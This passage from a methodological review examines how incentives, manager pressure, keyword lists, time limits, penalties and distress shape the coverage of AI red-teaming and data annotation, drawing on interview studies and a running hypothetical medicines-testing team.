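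Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report no explicit rule for when to stop. Interviewees talked about practical limits, such as the cost of querying commercial models and the amount of material to read. One lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its tests involved harmful content. Another interviewee said no dataset could be called representative, because new attacks keep appearing, and that the best anyone could do was cover as much as possible. That goal has no natural end, so the work will usually stop when the money runs out or a deadline arrives, and neither is evidence that few failures remain. The medicines team could set the hours for each group of drugs beforehand and record why each search ended.

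Most interviewees used language models or other classifiers to judge the replies. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Eight included some human checking, but most of the 22 interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers. One interviewee had removed 100 copyright prompts from a public benchmark because he disagreed with their labels.

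None of the 22 interviewees had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red-teaming, and 19 had studied only single prompts and replies. They could therefore have missed dosing errors that only a pharmacist would recognise, or failures that develop over a long conversation. The interviews do not measure how many of these they missed.

### Managers and keyword lists

In companies, someone other than the tester may decide when to stop testing. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including in-house testers, contractors and university researchers. They recruited interviewees through social networks and referrals; the average age was 26, and only two were women.

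One contractor's team made a weather system produce false disaster warnings and paused its sensors. The contractor said managers then ordered the team to stop the attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. Another contractor said his boss had hinted at the same thing on the fifth day of a test. Testing usually began after developers had built the product, when serious problems would be expensive to fix. Testers who expect managers to react this way have a reason to look for small problems.

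Keyword lists can also narrow the search. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. On another team, four people each monitored their own set of keywords and discussed nothing else. If the medicines team used a list of dangerous drugs, its testers would miss the reply saying that many people find a higher dose helps, because it doesn't name a drug.

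These accounts make it plausible that some exercises end early or cover too little, but Ren and colleagues had no independent count of missed failures. Managers might also have described the halted tests differently.

### Unclear instructions and limited time

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners who work on systems that recognise pedestrians and other objects. One said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Another said that the guidelines on one project did not define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators labelled them inconsistently. Clients' requirements could also lose details or change before they reached the annotators.

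A manager can see when annotators disagree because of a gap in the instructions, but may miss a mistake they all make because a supplier changed the instructions. The interviewees reported inconsistent labels, but their reports don't measure the error rate.

Crowdworkers may have nobody to ask. In a survey for *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), workers rated their need to connect with other workers at 3.58 out of 5 on average, partly to get help with unclear instructions. They found it hard to make contact through Toloka, the platform they used. Talking to each other could correct a misreading, but it could also spread one and make errors less independent. The medicines team could avoid spreading misreadings this way by answering questions itself and sending each answer to everyone.

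Time limits can push annotators towards easy items. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a project on evaluating explanations, gave annotators exactly 20 minutes for each training set of 15 to 40 examples. The organisers advised them to flag difficult examples, move on, and return only if they had time. They paid by the hour and did not expect everyone to finish. If the medicines team used the same rule for 40 conversations, ten of them hard, an annotator with time for only 30 might not label a single hard case. This is an inference from one project's instructions, not from measurements of annotation quality.

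### Rejected work and skipped items

Crowdworkers whose submissions are rejected can lose future jobs as well as the fee, because customers can choose workers by their past completion rates. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowdworkers to fight misinformation, reports that workers suggested they might avoid studies with repeated sessions because a rejection could damage their record. They might avoid hard items for the same reason. But the risk of rejection can also encourage effort, as Ho and colleagues' spelling experiment suggests. The risk may therefore improve work on tasks where effort helps, while driving workers away from tasks where it doesn't.

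Penalties for skipping could lead annotators to guess when they are unsure. *EmoBench-UA* (2025), a dataset of emotions in Ukrainian texts, banned annotators for a day if they skipped three pages in a row, and permanently if they submitted three pages in under 15 seconds each. An annotator who has just skipped two difficult pages therefore has a reason to guess on a third, and to wait a few seconds before submitting it.

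How often this happens depends on how the team chooses its items. If a fifth of pages are hard and they appear in random order, the next three will all be hard 0.8% of the time. If uncertainty sampling raises the share of hard pages to 60%, that figure rises to 22%. A rule that does little harm on ordinary data could therefore produce many guesses on a dataset of hard cases. The bans did happen, but guessing is only a possible result, and collecting five labels per text would have limited the damage from random guesses. The medicines team could offer a paid "can't tell" button that doesn't count as a skip, and use golden questions to catch people who press it too often.

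### Distress and avoidance

Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, held individual sessions of about an hour with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who design tasks and three platform employees. They recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit and referrals, and paid each participant $30. Participants described tasks they had worked on, then discussed possible warnings and filters for upsetting material.

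One worker said that parts of a task had become distressing but that they had "no option than to complete it". Several others wanted at least partial pay if they left a task because of its content. Another worker had abandoned a task because it was too brutal, while one had become used to harmful material. An upset annotator may rush or leave the worst items unlabelled, and someone who no longer reacts may rate a dangerous reply as mild. Qian and colleagues did not measure label quality, so they can't show whether any of this happened.

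Workers wanted specific warnings, but several task designers feared that warnings or filters would leave them with too few participants. Filters can also change who judges the material. If people who have lost a relative to an overdose opt out of the medicines team's task, the remaining annotators may notice different things, as outsiders did in *STAR*. Some task designers also worried that extra pay would attract people who would be better off avoiding the work.

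Red-teamers have to invent harmful requests as well as read the replies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argued that repeatedly playing a malicious person gives them distinct mental health needs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that few empirical studies had examined the psychological effects, and suggested letting red-teamers opt out, take breaks and choose their topics. If everyone can choose, the most unpleasant topics may get no red-teamers, so organisers need to count the hours spent on each topic.

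Most of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had no formal psychological support. One woman said that men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography had left or moved to other work, and that women had gradually taken over that testing. Her team still covered the topic but lost experienced testers.

### Volunteers, crowdworkers and salaried staff

The interviews suggest that each group has different reasons to make an effort and would leave different gaps.

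| | Reasons to work | Reasons to stop or avoid a case | Cases they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Curiosity, fun, concern, recognition | Loss of interest | Dull or slow searches |
| Crowdworkers | Mainly income | Distress, lost pay, damage to their record | Ambiguous or upsetting items |
| Salaried staff | Salary and professional role | Managers, release dates, assigned lists | Failures outside the list or expensive to fix |

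The groups overlap, and none of these studies gave all three the same task. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) comes closest to a measured comparison. Its annotators wrote conversations with questions based on supplied passages. External annotators earned a fee per conversation, while internal annotators earned an hourly wage and did most of the reviewing. Of the external conversations that internal annotators rejected, 74% had at least one automated comment indicating that the writer had not followed the instructions on complexity.

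This fits the idea that payment per item encourages quick, simple work. But the 74% refers only to rejected conversations. If reviewers rejected 10 of every 100 conversations, about 7 of the 100 had this fault and were rejected. If they rejected 50, the figure would be 37. The reviewers may also have preferred their own group's work, and the two groups differed in more than how they were paid.

Paying for time can also put specialists off. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how the organisation Tattle recruited social workers, journalists, psychologists and others to write safety prompts in 2024, and paid them for each workshop they attended rather than for each prompt. One author and policy consultant declined because they expected higher pay, yet the project ended with some of its contributor budget unspent. The medicines team could reserve some money to negotiate with a specialist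 whose knowledge nobody else has.

### Missing voices and untested motives

These interviews can't show how common a motive is. Inie and colleagues chose not to give exact counts for most of their findings. Even if three of 11 randomly chosen crowdworkers said they guessed on hard items, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 61%. Referrals add to the uncertainty because people tend to recommend others they know.

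People who declined to be interviewed may also have given different answers. Inie and colleagues approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners, of whom three accepted (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 people they invited (32%). Companies may have stopping rules that their employees can't discuss.

Larger surveys have the same problem. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) collected 639 complete and 308 partial responses in 2024 by offering a questionnaire as a task on two platforms. It couldn't reach people who had already left those platforms, some perhaps because customers had rejected their work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers through a workers' collective, whose members may be more dissatisfied than other workers or better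 informed about their conditions.

An interview also cannot establish that a motive changed the output. An annotator may have labelled accurately despite feeling rushed, or missed the footnote despite taking pride in careful work. Harvey and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether researchers had ever excluded an item because it seemed impossible to annotate. The medicines team could ask its annotators the same question and compare their answers with its records of skipped conversations.

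The team could also let a random half of its annotators skip items without penalty and limit how many the other half could skip. It would compare how many hard conversations each half labelled and how accurately each answered the same hard golden questions, counting skipped questions separately. If the half that could skip freely labelled fewer hard conversations and the other half made more mistakes, the limit would have been making annotators guess.
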